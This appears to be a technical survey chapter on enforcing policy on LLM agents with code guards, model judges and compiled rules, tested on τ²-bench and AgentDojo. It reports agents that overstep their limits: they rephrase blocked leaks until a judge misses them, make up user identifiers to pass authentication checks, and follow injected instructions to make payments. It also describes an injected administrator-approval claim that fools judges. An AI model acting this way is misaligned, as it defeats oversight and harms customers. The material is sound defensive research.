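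Attackers can raise a judge's miss rate by adding text to what it reads. Ray tested this with a short claim of administrator approval. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges in this test, and Gemma-2-9B's went from 23% to 80%. The same claim has no effect on R1 or R2, because their guards never read it.

### What the agent does after a block

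An agent whose email is blocked may write another. The guards for R1 and R2 remain sound whatever the agent proposes next, because the definition covers every possible sequence of proposals. A judge has no such guarantee and may approve a reworded version of a leak it blocked.

Ray's analysis includes this effect in the decision to block:

block if p × L − (1 − p) × F ≥ Γ

Here p is the probability that the proposal is a violation, L is the loss if it goes through, and F is the loss from blocking a permitted action. Γ is the expected later loss after a block minus the expected later loss after letting the action through. If the agent gives up when blocked, Γ may be close to zero. If it tends to rephrase the leak until the judge misses it, Γ is positive and a block is less useful than it appears. Logs from an agent without a guard contain no blocks, so they cannot be used to determine Γ. Ray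 constructs two systems with identical logs and judges, but preventing all violations leads to a different loss in each.

Ray then ran an agent on 949 AgentDojo attack cases, with a judge checking each tool call.

| | No judge | 3-billion-parameter judge | 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| User tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

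The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger one blocked far fewer, and its effect on attacks across the whole benchmark was not statistically significant. Ray repeated 389 of the cases with and without each judge. With the larger judge, 29 attacks succeeded only in the run without it and 22 only in the run with it. Ray takes those 22 as proof that blocking diverted the agent into other attacks. Some may be chance, since successful attacks without any judge also fell from 45 to 38 between the two experiments on the same cases. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same behaviour elsewhere, with agents finding other unsafe paths after a block and making up user identifiers to get past authentication checks.

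### Combining code with a model

A deployer can give a model a smaller part in the decision than a judge's. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model fills in a form and code makes the decision. Code supplies the fields it can compute, such as whether the task permits the tool. The model fills in the other fields, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, by choosing from fixed lists of values. For R3, the airline could have a model answer "does this text mention a passenger other than the recipient?" with yes, no or unclear. Code would then block the text on yes and hold it on unclear.

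This limits what an injected instruction can do, because the model cannot grant permission or invent a new answer. The instruction can still lead the model to choose the wrong value, and the code will then apply the rule correctly to a false fact. ActGov as a whole is therefore subject to the limits on judges, even though its last step is deterministic.

On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ActGov with any of four agent models, compared with 3.1% to 6.9% of attacks without a defence. The agents also completed fewer tasks when not under attack, with completion falling from 87.8% to 75.5% for DeepSeek-v4-pro. Zhang, Peng and colleagues had refined the rules, with human review, on half of AgentDojo's attack cases and tested them on the other half. When they applied the same rules to another benchmark, AgentDyn, attacks still failed, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks, against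 76.7% without a defence. A company could not expect to reuse rules written for a different kind of business.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a "decision gate" called JevAct. It uses code to check facts in the tool records and a model called Kev to answer questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a cancellation. Kev returns a probability for each of a few fixed answers, and JevAct counts the answer as no only if the probability of yes is 5% or less. One test compared the parts on 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

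| Checks before each change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without checking | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72.0% |

Code accounts for most of the gain. The last two rows differ by two tasks in a single trial, which could easily be chance. Both parts also check only whether a call follows the policy. Of 101 incorrect calls in a separate sample, 42 failed none of the policy questions, because the agent had misread what the customer wanted.

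JevAct sends a doubtful change back to the agent at most twice, and then runs the next proposal without checking it. This prevents endless loops, but an agent that persists will get a forbidden refund through. An airline that adopts the design should hold the third proposal for a person to review.

### What a model verifier costs

PolicyGuard, an earlier system, has a language model read the whole conversation before every call that changes something. *NOMOS* rebuilds this kind of verifier and compares it with its own deterministic guard in 250 simulated airline conversations.

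| | Guard | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls to check actions | 0 | 347 |
| Mean time per conversation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |

The verifier made conversations 74% longer, and task success did not differ significantly. With a smaller verifier model that ran locally, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 16% of tasks, compared with 32% with the guard. The guard's developers ran the comparison using their own version of the rival system, but its main finding is plausible because a model has to read a long text, while the guard looks up a few fields.

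Cost is a weaker argument against verifiers. *Think Before You Act* estimates that judging an airline task cost about 2.3 cents with GPT-4.1 and less than 0.2 cents with Kev. For R1 and R2, a verifier would add delay and errors without any benefit to the airline. A verifier makes more sense for the content of emails, because the airline has no exact alternative and a customer can wait some seconds longer for an email.

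### What remains outside the guard

These results apply only to actions that pass through the guard, and an agent with a stray access token, like the one in the PocketOS incident, can bypass it. Soundness for R2 means that no series of refund calls can pay one customer more than $500 a day, but it doesn't prevent the agent from promising a customer $2,000 in a chat reply.

A sound guard still enforces only the rule as written. NOMOS's guard for a banking agent allowed transfers only to people whom the user had named or had paid before. It refused every call that would have sent money to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent made the injected payment to somebody in the account's history, and the guard correctly allowed it under its rule. With a second agent model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. Those payments came to $41,250, of which $40,000 went out in four instalments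 during a task in which the user had only asked a question. Stopping them would take a rule that ties each payment to a request for it, which the NOMOS researchers had not yet tested.

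## Turning a written policy into guard rules

An airline writes its policy for staff, who know what a booking is and can ask a colleague about an unclear sentence. A guard has only a tool name, some arguments and the records it can look up. Somebody has to restate the policy as rules in those terms, and a mistake in a rule affects every decision the guard makes with it.

### Translating R1 by hand

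The translator starts by splitting the document into clauses that are each true or false of a particular booking. R1 has three, about flown legs, the booking's age and the fare. The policy describes when the agent may cancel, but the guard needs to know when to block, and negating the rule swaps its "and" and "or":

block = (a leg flown) OR (24 hours old or more AND not refundable)

A translator who negated the clauses but kept the "or" between age and fare would block a refundable ticket bought three days ago.

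The translator then marks which clauses code can check, using the tests in the previous section. Some sentences in a policy are not rules about actions. For example, the retail policy in τ²-bench includes a reminder to collect all the items in a list before calling the tool. A person would probably treat this as working advice, but an automatic translator turned it into a guard rule about item counts.

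For each checkable clause, the translator names the record and field needed to check it. This step exposes unclear wording, because code has to read a specific field. R1 covers bookings "under 24 hours old", but the booking database holds a creation time and the payment ledger holds a payment time. If the two times differ, the rule can give different results depending on which one the code reads. The pseudocode for R1 used the creation time. A programmer who chose that field only for convenience would have set airline policy without anyone at the airline knowing.

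The translator therefore takes such cases to the manager who owns the cancellation policy. The decisions below are the invented airline's own.

| Wording | Case that the wording leaves open | Owner's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Under 24 hours old | The customer reserves on Monday at 09:00, pays on Tuesday at 15:00 and asks to cancel on Wednesday at 10:00. The booking is 49 hours old, the payment 19 | Count from the booking, so block |
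| Under 24 hours old | The customer moved a month-old booking to a new date yesterday | The change does not restart the clock |
| Leg flown | The passenger missed the outbound flight | Not flown, so a refundable fare still qualifies |
| Leg flown | Two passengers share a booking and one has flown | Flown, for the whole booking |
| Refundable | Only the return leg has a refundable fare | Refundable only if every leg is |

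Next, the translator binds each rule to tools by checking the catalogue for every capability that can cause the effect the rule governs. This also shows where rules conflict. R1 lets the agent cancel a refundable $900 ticket, but R2 then blocks the $900 refund, leaving the customer with neither the seat nor the money. Whoever wrote the policy may never have considered the two rules together. Cancellations already wait for a person's approval, so the airline can have the reviewer arrange the refund before approving a cancellation like this.

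Finally, the owner signs a record of the translation that contains the original sentence, the restated rule, the fields, the tools and the decided cases. The cases matter most because a manager who cannot read the code can still judge whether the airline should refuse Wednesday's customer, and a programmer can turn each case into a test.

Hand-written guards can be faulty, as one of Reddy and colleagues' four was. Someone skilled must also spend time on every clause and every revision, so several groups have tried to automate the work.

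### The four passes of NOMOS

*NOMOS* describes a compiler, a program that translates a policy document into rules of a fixed form:

rule = (identifier, type, tools, condition, clause)

A rule's clause is the sentence quoted from the policy that the agent receives when the rule blocks a call. A rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition holds. If a fact needed to check the condition is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a prohibition allows it, so the compiler generally uses preconditions for anything that needs confirmation or authorisation.

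The compiler works in four passes:

1. **Parse.** Code splits the document into clauses and notes the section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model reads the clauses and proposes candidate rules. It completes the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list, and code derives the type. When an earlier version let the model write freely, some candidates came out inverted and blocked the permitted case. The model does this five times.
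3. **Resolve.** Code compares every candidate with the tools' schemas and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It also merges duplicates and drops candidates that fail a majority vote over the five runs.
4. **Materialise.** Code writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the extraction step uses a model. The developers ran the open model Gemma-4-26B on their own machines, so the policy never left the company.

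People still write the list of conditions. It has 34 entries for the benchmark's three kinds of business, each with the code that evaluates the condition, the arguments it reads and the tools that can change its value. The benchmark's airline policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, among other grounds. The compiler turned that sentence into "block `cancel_reservation` when `cancellation_ineligible`". A programmer wrote the function that evaluates `cancellation_ineligible`, which determines how to count the 24 hours. The compiler automatically matches sentences to conditions and tools, but an owner would still have to answer the questions about R1.

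### Defects in the extracted rules

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model proposed blocking every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookups needed to do so, so no conversation could have got past its first step. Four of the 53 retail candidate rules had this fault. The compiler repaired them by removing the two lookups from each rule's list of tools.

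Five candidate airline rules required the customer's confirmation for tools that only read or calculate, so a customer would have had to approve a flight status check. The compiler limited the confirmation requirement to tools that change something.

Another group of candidate rules check an argument that the tool does not have. The invented airline could easily make this mistake, because its refund tool deliberately has no customer argument. A precondition on a missing argument blocks every call, while a prohibition may never block any. In a later test on tasks in the Slack messaging program, 15 of 105 injection attacks got through rules that never blocked anything because they checked a missing argument.

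The last two defects are conditions that none of the business's tools can satisfy, such as an authentication requirement for an airline agent that has no authentication tool, and rules left attached to every tool because the compiler could not narrow them down.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Blocked the tool that satisfies the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Required confirmation for reading | 5 | 0 |
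| Read an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Condition that no tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Attached to all tools | 11 | 2 |
| **Structural defects** | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |
| Lost the majority vote | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| **Rules in force** | **10** | **5** |

Most of the reduction from 79 candidates to 10 rules, and from 53 to 5, comes from merging duplicates, because five runs over one document produce the same rule several times. The compiler rejected 27 airline candidates and only three retail ones.

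A larger model did not remove the problem. When the developers used a frontier model for extraction, six of its 91 candidates read arguments that the tools lacked. The model also produced an authentication rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools, but the guard dropped that rule when it loaded the rules.

To test the checks, the developers froze one pool of candidates for each business and compiled it with and without the checks. With every check on, they got eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could work. With no checks, they got 14 airline rules, eight of which could never work, and five retail rules, three of which could never work, including the authentication deadlock. The perfect score with checks is unsurprising, because the developers' definition of a rule that cannot work covers the same faults that the checks remove. The result without checks is more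 informative, although it counts broken rules and not failed conversations.

The checks cover one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass and still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. The compiler does not detect such deadlocks, so a deployer has to look for them.

### Compiled rules against hand-written ones

The developers also wrote 16 airline rules by hand and ran the same agent under each set of rules on 50 tasks, with five attempts per task.

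| Airline rules | Number | Preparation | Success on one attempt | Success on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| Compiled with Gemma | 10 | 40 model calls, no fee | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| Compiled with a frontier model | 14 | 40 model calls, $1.02 | 46.4% | 30.0% |
| Hand-written | 16 | An engineer's time | 42.8% | 28.0% |

The compiled rules did at least as well as the hand-written ones. The only statistically significant difference between the three rule sets was the Gemma rules' lead over the hand-written rules on a single attempt. With 50 tasks, a moderate difference in either direction could go unnoticed. The preparation costs leave out the work of writing the list of conditions.

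Task success does not show whether the rules cover the whole policy. The compiler found candidate rules in six of the airline policy's eight sections and in eight of the retail policy's 12. The developers replayed an unguarded agent's calls against both the compiled rules and the hand-written ones. The compiled rules blocked 97.4% of the airline calls that the hand-written rules blocked, but only 80.5% of the corresponding retail calls. The compiler had produced no rule for two retail clauses, on where refunds may go and on exchanging an item for itself. A missing rule produces no error message, so a deployer should list the clauses without rules and ask the policy's owner to review each one.

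### Reviewed rules, proofs and tests

Other systems check more than whether a rule can function, and each needs something in return.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which has a language model translate the policy into Datalog, a logic language for deriving facts from other facts. R1 might read:

```
Deny(a) :- Cancel(a, b), LegFlown(b).
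Deny(a) :- Cancel(a, b), not Recent(b), not Refundable(b).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Either line is enough to block the action. A coverage check tests whether each requirement in the policy has at least one rule, and a faithfulness check tests whether each rule has a source sentence. Software can also search for rules that contradict or duplicate each other. Datalog evaluation always finishes with a single answer, and the median decision took under a millisecond. FORGE guarantees that an action the rules deny will not run, provided that every action passes through it and its facts are correct. It does not formally guarantee that the rules translate the policy correctly, as Palumbo and colleagues state.

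FORGE's results depend on which tasks one counts. According to *NOMOS*, it raised the success rate on six selected airline and retail tasks from 58% to 98% (from 52 to 88 of 90 runs). On all 164 tasks, Palumbo and colleagues report a rise from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail, averaged over three frontier models. One of the three did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE. The gain came from the minority of cases in which FORGE blocked something. In those cases, airline success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while in the rest it stayed at 84.8%. A deployer whose agent seldom breaks the rules should expect the smaller gains.

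In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) have a model write both Python code for the guard and a contract, a formal statement of what must be true before and after the code runs. The system asks the user about unclear points, tests the code, and then uses a program called Nagini to try to prove that the code meets the contract. If the proof fails, the model revises its work using the error. A successful proof guarantees that the code meets the contract, but the same model wrote both. If the model took R1's 24 hours to run from payment, the proof would show only that the code counts from payment. Miculicich and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on a person checking the contract. When no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading itself, so a model could settle the question that the airline put to its policy owner.

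While the agent works, VeriGuard also uses a language model to read the agent's data and fill in the arguments for the proved code. The proof does not cover this step. R1 does not need the step, because the airline's records already hold the facts.

In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of successful attacks fell from 51.9% to zero. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one by one, the first draft of the code cut that share from 53.5% to about 10%, and it reached zero before they added the proof step. The benchmark so far gives no evidence that the proof stops additional attacks, though it may catch errors in cases the benchmark doesn't include.

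Zwerdling and colleagues built a system that writes a code guard for each tool. As *NOMOS* describes it, a model invents examples of compliance and violation, and the system turns them into tests and regenerates each guard until it passes. A separate suite of 61 hand-written tests scores the result. The method is close to ordinary software practice and needs no prover or model at run time. Its weakness is that the generated tests can misread the policy in the same way as the code.

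Other work compiles policies into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a model drafts Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. A program checks the drafts for syntax errors, inconsistencies with the tools and contradictions, and a second check tests whether they are faithful to the source. The model revises the drafts until they pass.

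*AutoCedar* (2026) first derives a formal target from material that people have reviewed, linking each part to its source sentence, and only then writes the policy. When a policy misses the target, the model receives a counterexample, a specific request that gets the wrong decision. The system met the target on all 221 tasks that came with one. On 200 cases with a known correct policy, which tested whether the system captured the intent, its output was equivalent to that policy in 89.0%, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. These were general access-control cases, not agent policies. The two results suggest that meeting a formal target is now easier than stating the right one.

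| Approach | What its checks establish | What people must still do | Needed while the agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NOMOS* | Each rule can function | Write the conditions; find missing clauses | Plain code |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Each requirement has a rule and each rule a source, as far as reviewers can tell | Review the rules | A Datalog engine |
| Miculicich and colleagues | The code meets its contract | Confirm the contract | Plain code, and a model to fill in arguments |
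| Zwerdling and colleagues | The code passes generated tests | Check that the tests match the policy | Plain code |
| *AutoCedar* | The policy meets a formal target | Review the material behind the target | Cedar's evaluator |

Nearly all of these figures come from the systems' own developers, who used different benchmarks and models, so the percentages can't be used to rank the systems. NOMOS's code is proprietary, but its developers published every rule they enforced.

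### When a verified rule is wrong

*NOMOS* reports a compiled rule that passed every check but would have blocked permitted calls. The benchmark's airline policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the compiler turned this into a prohibition on the tool that changes flights. But the same tool also changes the cabin, and another clause lets basic-economy passengers upgrade if they keep their flights. In a sample of successful runs by an unguarded agent, the rule would have blocked 15 calls. All 15 changed only the cabin, and at least four should have been allowed. The developers' hand-written rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. Palumbo and colleagues' rules correctly block changes of flight or date but not cabin upgrades.

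The translators disagreed about another clause in the same policy, which requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before making it. In NOMOS, each attempted change uses up a yes, so if a customer approves two cancellations in one message, the rule blocks the second. Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules accept a yes from anywhere earlier in the conversation, for any reservation, so a yes to a seat upgrade could cover a later cancellation that the customer never discussed. Sankar and colleagues, who had a model draft their rules and corrected them by hand, tie each yes to the exact arguments of one call. The choice of rule also affects the measured violation rate. An unguarded agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each needed its own yes, but in 36.8% if one yes covered a list of changes.

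A prover cannot choose between these readings, because the policy's sentence supports more than one. A deployer can find such clauses by having two people, or a person and a compiler, translate the policy separately, then running both sets of rules on the same calls. Any call that gets different verdicts goes to the policy's owner, as the Wednesday cancellation did. This would not have caught the basic-economy error, because both translations contained it. The owner therefore also needs to see some calls that get the same verdict from both, starting with the blocked ones.

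Translating by hand is enough for the airline's four rules, because settling questions with the owner takes longer than writing the code. A company with a hundred pages of policy has more reason to let a model draft the rules. NOMOS's structural checks also work on hand-written rules, because the checks need only the rule, the tool schemas and the list of conditions.

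## Testing the guards before release

The cases that the policy's owner decided, such as the Wednesday cancellation, are the first tests of the finished guard. They show whether the code applies a rule as the owner reads it, but not how often the guard will wrongly block ordinary customers, what the agent does after a wrong block, or whether an attacker can bypass the rule. The airline needs five kinds of test and should run the quickest first, because one coding error can spoil days of simulated conversations.

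| Test | What the airline needs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on both sides of each limit | Calls with the verdict the owner expects | Coding errors |
| Replay over recorded sessions | Logs of work done without the guard | False blocks on ordinary work |
| Full runs | A copy of the database and simulated customers | Whether the agent still completes its tasks |
| Attack runs | The same, with injected instructions | Harm that gets past the guard |
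| Precision audit | Someone to read the blocked calls | Which guard causes the false blocks |

### Cases on both sides of each limit

Suppose a customer has already received $300 today. A request for $200 brings the total to $500, which R2 permits, and a request for $201 brings it to $501, which R2 forbids. These cases catch a guard that was written to block "at least 500" where the rule means "more than 500". A guard that rounds to whole dollars would pass both, so the list also needs a request for $200.01.

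| Rule | Case | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | $300 refunded today, $200 requested | Allow |
| R2 | $300 refunded today, $201 requested | Block |
| R2 | $300 refunded today, $200.01 requested | Block |
| R2 | $300 refunded and $200 timed out today, $100 requested | Block |
| R2 | $500 refunded at 23:59, $100 requested at 00:01 | Allow |
| R1 | Non-refundable, unused, one second under 24 hours old | Allow |
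| R1 | The same booking at exactly 24 hours | Block |
| R1 | Refundable, one leg flown | Block |
| R1 | Refundable, status of one leg missing | Block |

The policy's owner has to supply the expected verdicts. If a programmer copies them from the guard's output, the guard will always pass. To look for gaps in the list of cases, the programmer can break the guard on purpose, for instance by deleting the line about flown legs, and check that at least one case now fails.

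Some faults depend on timing. If a customer has received $200 and two conversations each request $250 at the same moment, the guard must allow only one request. The airline should repeat this test many times, because the requests may not collide on the first attempt. It should also run each case through the whole program to confirm that a blocked call leaves the database unchanged and that no refund is issued if the guard crashes.

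Tests of deterministic guards need no model calls, so they can run after every code change. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model wrote 16 rules for an airline's six write tools in a single call. The rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written cases, so a few minutes of testing found an error before it affected any real or simulated customer.

### Replay over recorded sessions

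In a replay, the programmer runs the guard on each recorded call from sessions that an agent completed without it. Blocks may be correct in sessions that ended badly but are suspect in sessions that ended well. A rule that blocks most successful uses of a tool is probably wrong.

*NOMOS* describes a faulty rule that replaying past sessions exposed. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time such a request is legitimate. The rule passed every structural check, but it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests when replayed over the unguarded agent's successful sessions. About half of those sessions contained a payment request, so the rule would have disrupted much of the agent's work. The same condition guarded the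 tool that resumes a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. A deployer should therefore count blocks separately for each pair of rule and tool, since discarding the whole rule would have removed a useful check.

The developers flag any pair that blocks at least 90% of the calls in successful sessions. No pair in their airline and retail rules reached that threshold, although the airline rules blocked five of six new bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes. Most of those calls were blocked because the rules require a new confirmation for every change. The rule that wrongly blocked cabin upgrades for basic-economy passengers also stayed below the threshold, so a tester has to read blocked calls as well as count them.

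After a block, a recording continues as it did originally, but a live agent would change course, so a replay cannot predict how many tasks the agent will complete. It also gives no evidence about tools that nobody used. One airline tool, which issues travel certificates, never appeared in a successful session.

Before its pilot, the airline has no agent sessions to replay, but it can run the guards on cancellations its own staff made. Suppose the guard for R1 blocks 50 of 2,000 past cancellations. In each case, the employee broke the policy, the guard is wrong, or staff have been applying an exception that nobody wrote down. The programmer has to restore the records as they stood at the time. Otherwise the guard will use current records, which show that many of the passengers have since flown.

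### Full runs on τ²-bench

Only complete conversations can show what an agent does after a guard blocks it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which builds on an earlier benchmark, supplies such conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives the policy and 12 tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see.

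Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote each script in *τ-bench*, the earlier benchmark, so that the policy allowed only one correct outcome. The scoring program can then compare the final database with the correct one and check that the agent gave the customer any required information, however the conversation was worded. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks into those that require the agent to change something and those that require it to refuse.

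One successful run says little about reliability, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four successes in five attempts, pass^1 is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and pass^2 is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. Pass^5 is zero, because one attempt failed. Raising 80% to the fifth power would give 33%, which is higher than these five attempts support. For a customer service agent, pass^5 is more useful, because five customers with the same problem should all get the right answer.

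The simulated customer's mistakes affect every τ²-bench score. Barres and colleagues found customer errors in 40% of the retail conversations they checked, and critical errors in 12%. In telecom, where the simulated customer has its own tools and less freedom, the rates were 16% and 6%. Errors in the reference answers have also affected scores, and *SEATauBench* (2026) uses a corrected release of the airline and retail tasks. Scores are comparable only when the task release, customer model and program are the same.

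An agent may complete a run successfully and still break the policy, as in the *Concordat* experiments. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation.

The airline can build its own tasks in this style, with a test copy of its database, a script for each customer and the correct final state. About as many scripts should call for a refusal as for a change, so an agent cannot score well by refusing everything.

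### What four guards added for a cheap agent

Reddy and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Their agent used gpt-4o-mini, and gpt-4.1 simulated the customer. Four guards checked whether a booking qualified for cancellation, whether a baggage change fitted the allowance, whether the agent was changing the number of passengers, and whether it had read a record before changing it. In this experiment, 78% of the unguarded agent's failures were silent.

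Adding a guard required a change to the scoring. τ²-bench works out the final state by replaying the agent's calls on a fresh database, which has no guard. Reddy and colleagues therefore removed the blocked calls from the record before the replay, which would otherwise have executed the cancellations that the guard had stopped.

| | Runs per condition | Success without guards | Success with guards | Gain in points (95% interval) |
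|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, all 50 tasks | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| The same, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| 26 tasks where a guard blocked a call | 130 | 13.8% | 33.1% | 19.2 (6.9 to 33.1) |
| 24 tasks where no guard did | 120 | 46.7% | 51.7% | 5.0 (−5.0 to 14.2) |
| gpt-5.2, all 50 tasks | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

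The table splits the first experiment into 26 tasks where the guards blocked something and 24 where they didn't. Guards can help only where they block something, and 25 of the 31 additional successes came from the first group. The gain on the other 24 tasks could easily be chance. Consistency improved more than the average success rate did, with pass^5 rising from 8.0% to 26.0%.

The replication makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it used the same 50 tasks, and Reddy and colleagues had written the guards while referring to that benchmark's policy. Testing the unchanged guards on new tasks would give stronger evidence. Task selection can also inflate the gain, which was 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they contained many of these violations.

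Such guards did not improve success in two further experiments. In τ²-bench's retail part, the tools already enforce many of their own rules, so a forbidden call returns an error and changes nothing. On eight retail tasks, 40 of 64 runs succeeded without guards and 37 of 64 with them, a difference within chance. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models make correct sequences of tool calls, a guard against calls to non-existent tools blocked nothing in 200 entries. Success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. Most failures there came from calls in the wrong order, which the guard did not check.

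The gpt-5.2 result is weaker evidence than the gpt-4o-mini one because Reddy and colleagues ran the test once, with five attempts per task, and the interval nearly reaches zero. On the 18 tasks where a guard blocked something, success rose from 33.3% to 66.7% overall but fell on three tasks, so guards chosen for a weak model can obstruct a stronger one.

gpt-5.2 is also the strongest agent model in Reddy and colleagues' and NOMOS's tests. The 2026 experiments in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped their authority used no guards, so they do not show how much a guard would add. A deployer can estimate this for a new model from the share of tasks where the guards block something, multiplied by the gain on those tasks. For gpt-4o-mini, that is 26 ÷ 50 × 19.2, or about 10 of the 12.4 points. If a better model proposes fewer forbidden calls, this product shrinks, and any false blocks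 make up more of what the guards do.

The experiment does not fully establish what caused the recovery. A blocked agent received the reason for the block, which may account for some of the gain. Reddy and colleagues also did not test whether stating the same four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much. More forceful wording would not have helped the agent whose customer lied about a booking, because that agent was wrong about the facts.

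### Counting violations separately from success

A run can succeed and still violate the policy, so a full test should also report the share of changes that broke it. *NOMOS* measures this share on τ²-bench, with the open model Gemma-4-26B as both agent and customer. The developers checked the recorded calls against a separate set of hand-written rules to avoid grading the guard by its own rules.

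| | Changes attempted without a block | Violations | Violation rate | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no guard | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 0.94 |
| Airline, guard | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 0.01 |
| Retail, no guard | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 0.41 |
| Retail, guard | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 0.09 |

A violation rate can fall because an agent behaves better or because it does less. In the retail setting, the agent made almost as many changes with the guard as without it. In the airline setting, it made a third as many with the guard, which refused 226 attempts. Violations per conversation also fell, as the last column shows.

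All three remaining airline violations concerned the charge for extra bags. In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations broke two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, and most of the others involved a confirmation requirement that did not cover the tool for changing a customer's address. A programmer can fix faults like these once the test has located them.

The developers also had to test the hand-written checker. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give a second opinion on 160 calls, and it agreed with the checker on only about half. They then used the database records to review the 77 disagreements over clauses that the checker covered. The model was wrong about the facts in 30, and 43 were about how to interpret the confirmation clause. Three were violations that the checker had missed, and one remained unresolved. Adding two rules for the missed violations raised the measured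 violation rate in retail from 27.7% to 30.8% without the guard, and from 3.3% to 6.9% with it. Three disputed calls in a sample had exposed a fault that doubled the guard's apparent failure rate.

The two scores can be combined by counting only runs that succeed without a violation. With a guard, this share rose from 32.4% to 47.6% in the airline tests and from 41.0% to 47.8% in retail. Ordinary success in retail went from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference within chance, but 52 of the 239 successful runs without a guard had broken a rule. Nearly all of the retail gain in compliant successes disappears if one yes from the customer may cover several announced changes, so the policy's owner has to decide whether that is allowed before anyone can interpret the score.

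### Attack runs

Ordinary customers rarely try to make an agent work for somebody else, so the airline also has to test the agent by planting instructions in what it reads. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs this kind of test in four simulated settings: office work, the messaging program Slack, travel booking and banking. Within each setting, it pairs every user task with every attacker goal. Banking has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill, and nine goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, which gives 144 cases. The original version has 629 cases across the four settings, and a later version with more office goals, which other researchers have used, has 949.

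Programs check the state of the simulated accounts after each run, because a language model used as a judge might obey the injected instruction too. They produce three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker.
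- Attack success is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The NOMOS paper reports banking runs with Gemma-4-26B as the agent, under either the NOMOS guard or Progent. A model drafts Progent's permissions from each user's request. Each row covers 288 attack runs and 48 runs without an attack.

| | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
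| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent were in two bill-paying tasks. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account, so rules drafted from the request could not specify the recipient, and they allowed payment to the attacker's account. NOMOS's rule came from a written policy that allowed payments only to people the user had named or the account had paid before. It blocked payment to the attacker, but it also blocked the genuine payment when the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

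This comparison somewhat favours NOMOS, whose developers ran both systems, wrote the banking policy themselves, and revised it after looking at runs without attacks. They also used only Progent's automatic version, with Gemma drafting the rules. In their own tests on all four settings, Shi and colleagues used the stronger gpt-4o both as the agent and to draft the rules, and Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of utility. They automatically approved every request for wider permissions in those tests. When a person reviewed the permissions, no attack succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%.

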